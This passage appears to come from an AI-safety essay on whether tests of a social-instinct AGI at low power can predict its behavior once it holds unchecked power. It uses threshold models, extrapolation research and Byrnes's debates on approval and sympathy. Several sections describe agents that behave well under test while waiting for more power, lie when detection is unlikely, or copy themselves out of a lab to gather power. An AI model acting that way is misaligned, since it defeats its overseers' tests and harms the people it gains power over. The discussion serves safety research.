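They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions for a particular job or personality, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad answer was off by an average of 5 percentage points, but by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test set had made the bad answer more likely than not. The model was only answering questions about power, which is quite different from having it.

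### Cheaper estimates of rare behavior

Later researchers have found ways to measure small probabilities with fewer trials. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began by showing that testing one answer per query can miss harmful behavior. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful queries, and its most likely answer was harmful for only 1.6% of them. When the model answered each query 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% of the queries produced at least one harmful answer.

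They then altered the model's internal activations so that it gave harmful answers more often, and corrected for the change by weighting each answer. If an answer is 100 times as likely from the altered version as from the original, it counts as a hundredth of an answer. This method, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary counting. An experimenter might similarly weaken an agent's dislike of harming others, watch it defect more often, and use the same weighting to estimate the original agent's defection rate.

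Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, instead break a rare event into a series of more common ones. They select the prompts that produce the most extreme behavior, generate more prompts like these, and repeat. For example, if one in ten prompts passes at each of three stages, the probability of passing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. They measure the rates of excessively long and repetitive answers with as few as 200 trials.

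Such methods could greatly reduce the computation needed to measure a one-in-a-million defection rate at r = 16. But the measured rate applies only to the mixture of situations the experimenters sampled. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues built their own distribution of prompts and say their probabilities do not estimate what would happen in deployment.

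### More situations or more power

Jones and colleagues forecast behavior over a larger number of queries, assuming that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They did not study what happens when the distribution changes. Applied at r = 16, their method could forecast the worst of a million situations at r = 16. Raising r to 1,000 replaces those situations with ones that would never appear at r = 16, however many the experimenters drew. In the new situations, the neighbors are less able to retaliate, and the agent may have more to gain. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) found that a single change, adding a long-term goal to their test scenarios, sharply raised the rate of covert misbehavior in all five AI agents they tested.

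We could try to avoid this objection by treating power as one more feature that varies at random. If power varies naturally in the simulated world, situations with enormous power might be rare draws from the same distribution, in which case a forecast of rare draws would cover them.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows why this may not work. When a rare kind of input is missing from the test set, the straight line describes only the common kinds and may be much too low. One experiment used a reinforcement-learning agent crossing a grid to reach a goal. Most grids had no traps, but about 0.15% had many. A test set of 96 grids usually contained none of the trapped ones, while a deployment of 1,920 contained about three. If an agent's behavior on ordinary grids reveals little about how it handles traps, nobody can forecast its worst performance from ordinary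 grids alone. An agent's behavior toward neighbors who can fight back may similarly reveal little about how it treats neighbors who can't.

Schwarzer and Niekum had deliberately made the trapped grids rare, but they found the same kind of error with real conversations. They took chatbot users' prompts that the data set marked as toxic and scored each one by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

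In another experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. When the researchers drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the other families, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also proved that even if two distributions are almost the same by standard measures, their worst cases can be arbitrarily far apart in a large enough deployment.

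They address this by changing the agent instead of the forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a set of tasks into a small test group and a large deployment group, and adjust the agent until its results on the test group predict its worst cases in the deployment group. This reduced the squared error on new tasks by a factor of about 60 in the password game and 14 in the grid world. But ordinary training for higher reward did about as well there.

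The deployment group is hard to get for an agent that might gain unchecked power. Schwarzer and Niekum needed samples from both groups when the two came from different distributions. They had trapped grids to train on, but an experimenter has no safe examples of a real AGI that nobody can stop. Training agents in a simulation to be predictable from low to high power might still be worthwhile. It would make forecasts within the simulation more accurate, and perhaps give agents a habit of behaving consistently as they gain power, but assuming that the habit would persist outside the simulation is a further extrapolation.

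### When a known law supports the curve

Manufacturers extrapolate successfully from tests that are much shorter than a product's life. Escobar and Meeker mention satellites whose makers may have eight months to test components that must work for 10 or 15 years. In accelerated life testing, engineers run a product harder than customers will, count the failures, and calculate how long it would last in ordinary use. A washing machine bearing might typically last 12 years at eight loads a week. At 112 loads a week, it would last about ten months if washing more often does not change how many loads the bearing can survive.

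For some products, chemistry supplies the curve. The Arrhenius relationship says how a reaction speeds up with temperature:

reaction rate ∝ exp(−E/kT)

T is the absolute temperature, k is a physical constant, and E is an energy that engineers can estimate for the reaction. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, a component that fails through this reaction ages about 78 times as fast at 125°C as at 55°C, so six weeks in an oven at 125°C correspond to about nine years of use at 55°C. If the engineers didn't know the chemistry, they might fit several curves to the oven results and get very different predictions for 55°C, much as the two curves give different values at r = 1,000.

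The law is useful only if the mechanism that causes failure in the test also determines the product's life in normal use. ASTM, which publishes technical standards, calls this crucial in a guide to predicting service life from such tests. If the component melts at 125°C, its life in the oven can't be used to predict how long slow corrosion would take to ruin it at 55°C. Similarly, an agent that occasionally defects at r = 16 because it misjudges how hungry its neighbors are may defect deliberately at r = 1,000. Both kinds of defection would count toward the same rate, but a trend fitted to the mistakes would not predict the deliberate defections.

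Accelerated tests also usually extrapolate in the safer direction, from harsh conditions to mild ones, whereas a series of tests at rising power extrapolates from mild conditions to harsh ones. Giving an agent total control over a simulated village is closer to accelerated testing, because the agent has at least as much control in the test as it would in deployment.

Escobar and Meeker accept that engineers can sometimes justify an extrapolation without a physical law if they have extensive experience with the same kind of failure under the same kinds of stress. Nobody has this experience with AGIs that hold unchecked power. Littlewood and Strigini considered ordinary software harder to extrapolate than most hardware because it tends to fail on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, not because some identifiable stress becomes too great. They said that nobody knew how to measure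 the stress of a program's environment well enough to predict the program's reliability in another. The power ratio r could serve as a measure of stress for a social-instinct agent only if researchers knew what makes the agent defect and how that cause depends on r.

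## Why behavior can change above the tested range

If an agent decides by calculation, we can write down exactly how its behavior depends on r. Suppose it compares what it would gain by harming a neighbor with what that would cost it. It defects when

G > P(r) + s

G is the gain, P(r) is the expected punishment at power level r (the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it), and s is how much the agent dislikes harming others when no punishment can follow.

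As an invented example, let G be 10 and P(r) be 100/(1 + r), so the expected punishment is 50 between equals and shrinks toward 0 as the agent gains power. If s is below 10, the agent starts to defect above a threshold of

r = 100/(10 − s) − 1

If s is 10 or more, the agent never defects. The table compares three agents, first with a fixed gain and then with a gain that grows slowly with power.

| Intrinsic cost of harm, s | Total cost of defecting at r = 16 | Threshold if the gain is always 10 | Threshold if the gain is 10 × r^0.1 |
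|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9 | 9 | about 7 |
| 8 | 13.9 | 49 | about 18 |
| 12 | 17.9 | none | about 40 |

Tests up to r = 16 catch only the agent with s = 0. The other two pass every test, although one would turn on its neighbors at r = 50 and the other never would. When s is close to the gain, a small increase in s raises the threshold sharply, from 99 at s = 9 to 999 at s = 9.9.

A more powerful agent can usually take more, so assuming a fixed gain is optimistic. In the last column, the gain grows only from 13.2 at r = 16 to about 20 at r = 1,000, but this is enough to make the agent with s = 12 defect from about r = 40.

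If an agent refuses a gain of 10 at r = 16, this shows only that its s is at least about 4.1. Experimenters can learn more by offering a larger gain, without raising r. If they offer 15 at r = 16, the agent with s = 8 defects and the one with s = 12 still refuses. Removing the punishment would be even more informative.

Experimenters may also get a warning if the agent sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose it defects with probability

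1/(1 + exp(P(r) + s − G))

With a gain of 10, the agent with s = 8 defects about 0.1 times per 1,000 episodes at r = 8 and about 20 times at r = 16. The agent with s = 12 defects only about 0.4 times at r = 16, so the two no longer look alike. But if the first agent weighs its options twice as precisely (the exponent doubles), its rate at r = 16 also drops to about 0.4. A more capable agent would probably make fewer such slips, and could therefore switch with less warning.

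### When the weak cannot retaliate

Punishment often consists of other people no longer cooperating. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose a weak agent cooperates until the strong one defects, and retaliates in every round after that. The strong agent receives c points in each round of mutual cooperation, t points in the round when it defects, and p points in each round of retaliation. If it discounts later rounds by γ, continued cooperation is worth c/(1 − γ) and defection is worth t + γp/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good when

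γ ≥ (t − c)/(t − p)

With t = 5, c = 3 and p = 1, the strong agent cooperates if γ is at least 0.5. If retaliation hurts less, so that p = 2.5, γ must be at least 0.8. At p = 3, γ would have to be 1, so no agent that discounts the future at all will cooperate. Retaliation still cuts the strong agent's payoff from the 5 points a round it got by exploiting a cooperative neighbor to 3, but this doesn't deter it because it does just as well in a permanent conflict as in a partnership.

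We can add power to the example by letting retaliation reduce the 5 points by 4/r. The condition for cooperation becomes γ ≥ r/2, so an agent with γ = 0.9 stops cooperating above r = 1.8. Weaker agents can sometimes restore the threat of retaliation by acting together, but not against an agent stronger than all of them combined.

An announced last round can expose cooperation of this kind, as it did with GPT-4o's king in Borah's game.

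### Waiting for more power

An agent may also behave well because it expects to have more power later. If it defects now, its developers may retrain or delete it, and it would lose any later opportunity. In the fixed-gain example, the agent with s = 0 would gain a net 4.1 points by defecting at r = 16. But if it sees a 1% chance of a later opportunity worth 1,000 points, waiting is worth 10 points. It therefore behaves well at every tested level, including those where it would otherwise have defected.

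All three agents in the table could then have the same record, and testers could not tell them apart by running more episodes. Suppose that out of 100 agents, 80 are kind, 10 are ruthless and impatient, and 10 are ruthless and patient. The tests remove the impatient ones, but 10 of the remaining 90 agents (11%) are still ruthless, and longer testing would not lower that share.

A more convincing simulation doesn't solve this problem, because an agent that believes its world is real can still wait for a better opportunity if it expects its power to grow. Experimenters would have to convince it that no better opportunity will ever come. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes warns against mistaking fear of getting caught for niceness, because a ruthless AGI with this fear would wait until it had a really good plan.

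### Byrnes's argument with himself

Designers of a social-instinct AGI hope to give it a high s, through rewards such as Approval Reward, so that it behaves well without needing to fear anyone. Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether the resulting motives would survive an extreme imbalance of power, and he presents the question as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist's first argument is about the desire for prestige. Some people in Byrnes's circles think humans mostly act to maximize their future status. Byrnes thinks this theory explains less than its supporters believe, but he accepts that the motive is real and sometimes very important. A superintelligence with the same motive might brainwash people into admiring it, then alter their brains so that they could admire it even more.

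The pessimist also thinks honesty is fragile. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A superintelligence could devise lies so unlikely to be discovered that it would never imagine getting caught, and then nothing would stop it from lying. The pessimist concludes that Approval Reward can produce some cooperation among people of comparable power, who can catch and shame one another, but can't make a superintelligence nice to humans.

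The optimist accepts that Approval Reward produces some desires of this kind, but argues that it also produces pride in one's own virtues. For example, people sometimes care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, but this doesn't lead them to brainwash the character, who doesn't exist. The pessimist objects that some people write themselves into fan fiction and have the hero compliment them. The optimist dismisses this as very uncommon.

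The pessimist argues that pride may work for a while but needs real experiences of approval and of getting caught to last. In the pessimist's view, people's behavior goes badly wrong when they have no social contact, and also when they have unchecked power over others. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble, but admits that Lee did not have absolute power. The optimist also suggests that if human niceness needs occasional contact with reality, researchers might find the mechanism responsible and adjust it in an AGI. The pessimist doubts this, for reasons that come up again in Byrnes's dilemma about updating.

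The optimist's last argument is about Byrnes's own honesty. Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. But when he is confident that he is right, he hardly minds disagreeing with someone in public, even if that person will think less of him. If he mainly feared disapproval, we would expect the opposite. The optimist concludes that Byrnes takes pride in being honest and correct, and fears failing by that standard even in private.

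Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind are robust to extreme power imbalances, but that they arise only in a certain kind of setup. This seems reasonable, but the evidence is mostly introspection by someone who has never had unchecked power. Byrnes could be right about why he avoids lying today and wrong about what he would do after thirty years with no one able to contradict him.

He also stages a second debate, about slow change. The pessimist fears that an AGI that wants people to feel pleasure, but also wants to respect social norms, will gradually shift the norms until they permit what it wanted. The optimist replies that an AGI with foresight would notice the pattern and object to it. Byrnes concludes that the problem is not unsolvable in principle, but that designers have to balance the two motives correctly, and nobody knows the right balance. Counting defections could miss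 this failure completely, since no single step would look like a defection.

### Where durable pride might come from

*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), also by Byrnes, explains how pride could prevent deception. In its example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and wants his approval. Alex could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest. The trick would please Hugh later, but Alex judges the plan now by imagining how Hugh would react to it, and the imagined Hugh is appalled. The plan therefore feels bad to Alex even if he is sure it would work.

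If an AGI judged its plans this way, its power over the real Hugh would matter much less, because the imagined Hugh would object to a plan even if the real one could never discover it. Byrnes thinks some people act on their self-image when they are confident nobody will find out, or even when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it.

A commenter suspected that Alex's restraint might still be a proxy for long-term cooperation, since Hugh would turn against Alex if he learned the truth. Another asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted from what is actually good. Byrnes presents the example as something to learn from and says he has no plan for building such an AGI.

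Copying Alex's admiration for Hugh might not be enough. The AGI may sometimes win Hugh's approval without being honest, so Byrnes expects it to learn to come across as honest before it learns to be honest. It would then happily lie for approval. He prefers to start from something the agent enjoys for its own sake. Someone who loves wine may come to admire other wine lovers and take pride in being a connoisseur. Similarly, an AGI that hated confusion and delighted in understanding might come to take pride in finding the truth and sharing it.

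Byrnes admits this is a convoluted way to get honesty. His pessimist finds it terrifying to rely on such a mechanism under unprecedented power, new technology and self-modification. His optimist hopes it is one case of a simpler principle that nobody has found yet.

Experimenters would have difficulty using ordinary honesty tests to distinguish an honest AGI from one that only wants to seem honest. They could look for cases where the two motives lead to different actions, such as when the AGI could withhold an unwelcome truth without anyone noticing. An AGI that volunteers the truth even though this hurts its reputation is behaving as an honest AGI would. But a patient AGI that only wants to seem honest could do the same to win the experimenters' trust.

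### Whether to keep updating

Byrnes's pessimist thought good motives need contact with real people, for deep reasons that come from what Byrnes calls the visceral reaction updating dilemma. Suppose some system labels the AGI's experiences as good or bad, or honest or dishonest. The AGI learns gut reactions from these labels, and those reactions influence what it wants to do. Its designers have to decide whether this learning should ever stop.

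If it continues, the AGI will eventually reach situations, such as those created by new technology, where the labels no longer match what the designers meant. An AGI with great power might make this happen sooner. For example, if people praise everything it does because they fear it, an AGI that learns from their reactions may learn that everything it does is good.

If the learning stops, the AGI's old reactions may lose their meaning as the world changes and the AGI understands more. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes discusses an AGI whose designers made it value the concept of "human flourishing." A new situation may fit some parts of this concept very well and others badly. A person in doubt would keep thinking and consult their social instincts. An AGI without such instincts might form a preference almost at random, or build new concepts that it doesn't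 care about.

*Perils* also describes a case in which nobody will ever discover the harm. An all-powerful being called Omega offers Byrnes a series of buttons. He would press one that puts a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye and saves 100,000 people from HIV. He would refuse to press a later one that destroys a planet of billions of happy aliens and gets his spouse a small bubble tea, because just thinking about the aliens' suffering triggers a negative reward in his brain, as stubbing his toe does.

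In the second case, an AGI's reward function depends only on its outward behavior and the results. The AGI breaks small rules without getting caught, receives reward, and learns that breaking rules undetected is generally a good idea. Eventually it may copy itself out of the lab and start gathering power. In the threshold formula, any s this AGI started with would wear away with experience.

Byrnes thinks the human brain avoids this partly by updating selectively. It learns what a person is from people who are present, and mostly stops updating when they are absent, so people don't learn to stop caring about a friend who has left the room. This helps with one part of the dilemma, but it might not protect an AGI whose subjects are present and too frightened to complain.

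Both sides of the dilemma feel unacceptable to Byrnes, but he now regards it as unavoidable, and as one humanity would face even without AGI. He leans toward continued updating, because people already live that way, and he would trust the AGI to use foresight to protect the values that matter to it. This foresight helps only if the AGI's values are still good when it begins to protect them.

Experimenters might be able to detect wear of this kind in long tests by holding r constant and checking whether small, easily excused violations become more common as the agent gains experience. They would probably see much less of the trouble that follows when an agent stops updating, unless the simulated world also changes in ways that strain the agent's concepts, for example through new inventions.

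### Who still counts

An AGI could keep its sympathy but stop applying it to humans. Byrnes's *Social drives 1* (2025) lists five ways Sympathy Reward can fail to respond to suffering. The agent may not be paying attention to the sufferer, may not see the sufferer as a person, may see them as an enemy or as unimportant, or may wrongly believe that they are doing fine. Power could plausibly contribute to all five. For instance, a ruler can avoid visiting the poor, and may hear only good news from officials who are afraid to report bad news.

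Unimportance has the most direct connection to power. Byrnes thinks the strength of our sympathy for someone depends on how aroused we become when we see them, which roughly tracks how much is at stake for us in dealing with them. A neighbor who could ruin an agent has its full attention. If the neighbor becomes harmless and useless to the agent, its sympathy may fade even though its reward function hasn't changed.

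This would make s fall as r rises. In the fixed-gain example, suppose s starts at 12 when r = 1 and falls by 10% each time power doubles. At r = 16, s is about 7.9 and the agent still cooperates. It starts to defect at about r = 33, although it would never defect if s stayed at 12.

Being near people who suffer may not be enough to prevent this. A commenter on *Perils* pointed out that before the 18th century almost nobody objected to slavery, even though many people lived with slaves and saw them suffer every day. The commenter took this as a sign that much of morality comes from culture instead of innate instincts. If so, whom an AGI cares about might depend heavily on whom it talks to and admires. Byrnes notes that some people start caring about bees because their friends do, and that people can also stop caring in the same way.

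Engineers have more control than evolution had over what an agent's innate detectors respond to. Byrnes suggests using ordinary machine learning to tune an AGI's detectors to human faces and speech. But people could trigger the detectors and still seem unimportant to the AGI. Before any defection, experimenters might notice that a more powerful agent predicts its neighbors' needs less accurately or spends less time observing them.

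### Learned functions far from their training data

An agent's dislike of harm can also change with power because the neural network that computes it learned only from situations in which the agent had less power. The network still produces an output when the agent has more power, and researchers have found some patterns in what that output will be.

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), Xu, Zhang and colleagues studied simple networks made of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive input unchanged. Such a network computes a function made of flat pieces. Inside the training range, many small pieces can approximate almost any curve. Almost immediately outside that range, the function becomes nearly a straight line along any direction from the origin. A straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the networks' outputs outside the training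 range.

A social motive can weaken too slowly for the tests to reveal it, and the decline can continue indefinitely above the tested range. Suppose a network receives r directly as an input and has learned an intrinsic penalty for harm of 12.0 at r = 1 and 11.7 at r = 16. If the line continues, the penalty reaches zero at about r = 600. At r = 1,000 it is about −8, so the agent now has a motive to harm others.

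Xu and colleagues proved that these networks can extrapolate correctly if the true relationship is linear and the training data cover every direction. The networks did much worse when the researchers held one input constant or let it vary in only one direction. Missing combinations cause a similar problem, for example when every training photograph of a camel shows a desert. An agent that has never held great power without witnesses has the same kind of gap in its experience, even if it has lived in many villages.

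In networks that process images or text, predictions often drift toward a constant as inputs become less familiar. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found this tendency across eight datasets. The constant was close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals inside the network, so its fixed internal constants determined more of the output. The pattern had exceptions, including adversarial inputs.

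When a network falls back on a constant output for unfamiliar inputs, whether that output is safe depends on the training data. In one of Kang and colleagues' tasks, a network could label its input or abstain, scoring 1 point for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A blind guess among ten equally common categories would score −3.5 points on average, so abstaining is the best constant choice. Kang and colleagues suggest designing tasks so that networks fall back on such cautious choices. But suppose that only one action in 100 harmed anyone in an agent's training, with a penalty of 12 points. A network trained to predict the penalty by minimizing squared error would fall back on the average, 0.12 points, and the agent would treat an unfamiliar atrocity as almost harmless.

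Layer normalization, a step that rescales the signals inside a network, helps to explain why some networks follow a line outside the training range and others level off. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that in the limit of infinitely wide networks, a single such step keeps the expected output within a fixed bound, however far the input is from the training data. Without it, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. In their experiments with ordinary networks, those without the step continued the local trend, while those with it quickly leveled off. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes both as the same mechanism, in which the function's last straight piece or last constant value extends forever because there are no data outside the training range to make it bend again.

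A dislike of harm that levels off, like the capped guilt term in Harvest, can become too weak to prevent it if the gain from harm keeps growing.

The agent's network faces the same ambiguity as an experimenter choosing between curves. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026), Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues compared x² with 4^(x−1). The two never differ by more than about 0.26 between x = 1 and x = 2, but at x = 10 they are 100 and 262,144. They also proved a limit on how well any test inside the training range can distinguish two such functions. For example, if the functions typically differ by 0.01 and the data are 100 points with a noise standard deviation of 1, no test can exceed about 52% accuracy on both functions.

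How a model represents its inputs can strongly affect how well it extrapolates. Aguilar and colleagues trained two identical networks on one cycle of a sine wave, and both had an error of about 0.3% within that range. Outside it, the network that received x had an error of 156%, while the one that received sin x and cos x still had an error of 0.3%, because its new inputs matched its old ones. An agent might similarly carry its concern for others to new power levels if it represented a choice by how much someone would suffer, regardless of who held power. Its designers would still need to know that it had learned this representation, and they couldn't learn that from its test results alone. Aguilar and colleagues also show that data from just past the edge of the training range can distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions inside it.

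It is unclear how far these results apply to a brain-like AGI. Most concern networks that learn one fixed function, whereas an AGI would plan, reason about its new position and continue to learn. It might recognize that a million starving strangers are like one starving neighbor in the way that matters. But its reasoning would still draw on learned judgments about what is good or bad, and those judgments could be wrong for the same reasons as in simpler networks.

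### Why safe behavior may transfer worse than skill

An agent that gains power may remain competent but become less careful. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that this is partly due to the nature of safety itself. To act safely, an agent must often consider details it could ignore if it only wanted to finish the job. The safe action can therefore change greatly when the task changes slightly, which makes safe behavior harder to learn from examples.

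Slutzky and colleagues make this precise for a simple control problem, in which a controller steers a system and the task determines which deviations are penalized most. A safe controller must also perform well under the worst disturbances within a limit. The paper compares the Lipschitz constants of two rules, one that assigns an ordinary controller to each task and one that assigns a safe controller. A Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in input that caused it. Earlier research links a higher constant to a function that is harder to generalize.

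In a one-dimensional case where control actions have unit effect and unit cost, their theorem reduces to

Lipschitz constant with safety ≥ 1/(6a) × Lipschitz constant without safety

Here a is the share of the system's current state that carries over to the next step. If a = 0.01, the safe rule is at least about 17 times as sensitive to the task. If a = 0.2, the lower bound falls to 0.83 times, so the theorem does not guarantee that the safe rule is more sensitive. But in simulations, the estimated constant was consistently higher with safety, including in cases the theorem does not cover.

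They then trained student agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety, and measured how far each student's actions were from its teacher's. Some students flew a simulated quadcopter, where safety meant avoiding banned regions or coping with unexpected forces. Another student was a small language model that learned from GPT-5.2 to handle customer records. Its safe teacher would, for example, warn the user about an invalid email address before continuing. Each setting measures error on a different scale, so errors can be compared only within a setting.

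| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple control problem | Safe | 2.16 | 4,018 |
| Simple control problem | Unsafe | 1.36 | 33.8 |
| Quadcopter | Safe (avoids banned regions) | 0.61 | 145 |
| Quadcopter | Safe (copes with forces) | 0.71 | 194 |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Customer records | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

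On the training tasks, the students of safe and unsafe teachers did about equally well in the customer-records setting, and errors in the other two settings were all small. On new tasks, the error was higher with a safe teacher than with an unsafe one: about 119 times as high in the control problem, six to eight times for the quadcopter, and 1.5 times for customer records. The effect was weakest for customer records, the setting closest to current AI agents.

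Slutzky and colleagues tested new tasks rather than new levels of power, and their students learned only by imitation. A social-instinct AGI might do better because it would learn from its own rewards. But great power would also bring it new tasks, and acting kindly in them may depend on many details. An agent that has learned to collect grain in a village could probably learn to collect taxes in a country. To avoid ruining anyone, it would also need to know who has had a bad harvest, who is in debt and who is too proud to ask for help.

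This kind of failure can occur well within the tested range. Experimenters can move an agent to an unfamiliar village at the same power level and measure its farming skill and its treatment of its neighbors separately. If its harvests remain good but more of its neighbors go hungry, its concern for them has transferred less well than its farming skill.

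## Structural arguments that could replace missing tests

Engineers who know the chemistry of a component can heat it for a few weeks and predict how it will age over years. A structural argument could similarly support predictions about an agent that will hold more power than anyone can test. It gives a reason, based on how the agent or its situation works, to expect certain behavior at power levels where nobody has observed the agent. Designers would still need tests to check the argument's premises. At least five such arguments are available, and each rules out only some of the ways power could change behavior.

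### Saturation

If nobody in a simulated world can detect or punish an agent, a deployed AGI cannot have less to fear than that agent does. If the agent understands its position and still behaves well, it should also behave well in deployment, provided nothing else there tempts it more.

Setting the expected punishment in the threshold formula to zero shows how much this helps. An agent then defects whenever its gain exceeds s, its intrinsic dislike of harm. If the gain is 10 × r^0.1, the agent with s = 8 defects at once. The agent with s = 12 defects when r^0.1 exceeds 1.2, which happens at about r = 6.2 instead of 40. The table adds two agents with a stronger dislike of harm.

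| Intrinsic cost of harm, s | Threshold with punishment | Threshold without punishment | Do tests up to r = 16 without punishment catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 7 | defects at every level | Yes |
| 8 | about 18 | defects at every level | Yes |
| 12 | about 40 | about 6.2 | Yes |
| 14 | about 73 | about 29 | No |
| 20 | about 1,070 | about 1,024 | No |

The last two agents pass because the largest gain they meet in the tests is 13.2, at r = 16. Experimenters could offer them larger gains at the same power level. With no punishment, the gain at which an agent gives in equals s, so this would measure s directly. An agent that refuses a gain of 25 should also refuse every smaller gain of the same kind. But the experimenters would need some other reason to think that no gain in the target range is larger than 25, and an AGI may want things that no simulated world contains.

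Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* separates four features of an AI's motives that help show what saturation covers. Ambition is how much the AI wants the power it could get by going rogue, and satisfaction is how happy it is with its best alternative. Failure aversion is how much it wants to avoid the results of a failed attempt. Inhibition is how averse it is to the means it would have to use. In the threshold formula, ambition and satisfaction together determine the gain, failure aversion corresponds to the expected punishment, and inhibition corresponds to s.

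Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI risk assumes an AI that can take over so easily that failure aversion hardly matters. A test without punishment creates this condition on a small scale, because failure aversion no longer affects the AI's choices. But the argument also assumes that the AI has so many routes to power that it can get around its inhibitions, and a simulated village offers only a few.

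Experimenters could support the argument by lowering the expected punishment in steps, for example from 5 to 1, 0.1 and 0. If the defection rate stops changing before the punishment reaches 0, they have less reason to worry that a slight fear of punishment is still restraining the agent. They should also check that an agent without social terms in its reward function defects freely in the same setting, since a test without punishment is worthless if the agents suspect that someone outside is watching. Even a convincing test would cover only the agent's present motives, so a short period in power without punishment can't show whether its concern for others would fade over thirty years.

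### A worst case inside the tested range

Power might also reduce the temptation to harm others. A hungry farmer has a strong reason to take a neighbor's grain, while a ruler with full granaries would gain little from it. If temptation is greatest at a moderate power level that experimenters can test, an agent that behaves well there should also behave well at higher levels.

Suppose, for example, that the gain from harming a neighbor is 200/(10 + r), which shrinks as the agent's own stores, r, grow. The expected punishment is 100/(1 + r), as before. The temptation is the gain minus the expected punishment, and the agent defects if the temptation is greater than s.

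| Power level r | Gain | Expected punishment | Temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2 | 50.0 | −31.8 |
| 9 | 10.5 | 10.0 | 0.5 |
| 21 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| 64 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Temptation peaks at about r = 21, so an agent with s = 2 never defects. An agent with s = 1.5 defects between about r = 13 and r = 43. If experimenters tested it at r = 1, 4, 16 and 64, they would see it defect only at r = 16.

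The argument can still hold if sympathy fades somewhat as power grows. Suppose an agent's s is 4 at r = 1 and falls by 10% each time its power doubles. Then s is about 2.5 at the peak and 1.4 at r = 1,000, which is enough at both levels.

An extremely powerful AGI might have to give up only a tiny fraction of its resources to spare people. Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light, so an AGI able to collect the rest could leave Earth to its inhabitants and lose almost nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to cause human extinction, are not reassured by this. In a passage that Carlsmith discusses, they argue that an AI with many complicated preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it could always do slightly better with a little more matter and energy.

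An agent with no dislike of harming people would therefore take the last billionth as well. An agent with even a slight dislike of harming people may leave them alone, if that dislike doesn't weaken as the agent gains power. Carlsmith makes the related reply that even if one of an AI's preferences favors taking over, its inhibitions and its aversion to failure may outweigh that preference, unless taking over has almost no downside for the AI.

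The gain may not shrink if people remain a threat. A ruler with full granaries doesn't need the villagers' grain but might still want to disarm them. An AGI might likewise have little use for people's resources but a strong motive to stop them from building a rival AGI. That motive could be strongest when the AGI is powerful enough to act but still vulnerable, and that level of power may be far above the tested range.

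To use this argument, experimenters would need to see defections rise to a peak and then become rarer at the highest levels tested, and to understand why the decline happens. In an actor-critic agent, they could also read the critic's estimate of how much reward the agent expects from harming a neighbor, which should fall as r increases. But a new option, such as the agent copying itself, could create a second peak that experimenters could not predict from the defection counts or the critic's estimates.

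### Bounded temptation

If there is a limit to how much an agent can want any prize, and its aversion to harming others is stronger than that limit, no prize can lead it to harm others. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley, develops a version that relies on payment instead of a dislike of harm. They want developers to train AIs to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power, so that an AI would, for example, choose $40 for certain over a 50% chance of $100. They intend this as a fallback in case an AI turns out to have bad goals.

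Their ideal AI values total wealth of w dollars at

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw)

The number α sets how risk-averse the AI is, and the main example uses α = 0.01. At that value, $1,000 already gives the AI a utility of 0.99995. Utility can never exceed 1, so gaining even the whole universe would add almost nothing.

Suppose the AI has a probability p of succeeding if it rebels, and a failed rebellion leaves it with nothing. If it cooperates, it has a probability q of receiving a promised payment of x dollars. Rebellion is worth about p, and cooperation is worth q × u(x). The AI cooperates if

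x > −(1/α) × ln(1 − p/q)

With p = 50% and q = 51%, the payment must be about $394, or about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future income by 10% a year. An AI that valued money in proportion to its amount would want more than half the universe for the same concession.

| Chance that rebellion succeeds, p | Chance that people pay, q | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | $81 |
| 50% | 51% | $394 |
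| 90% | 99% | $240 |
| 98% | 99% | $460 |
| 99% | 99% | No payment is enough |

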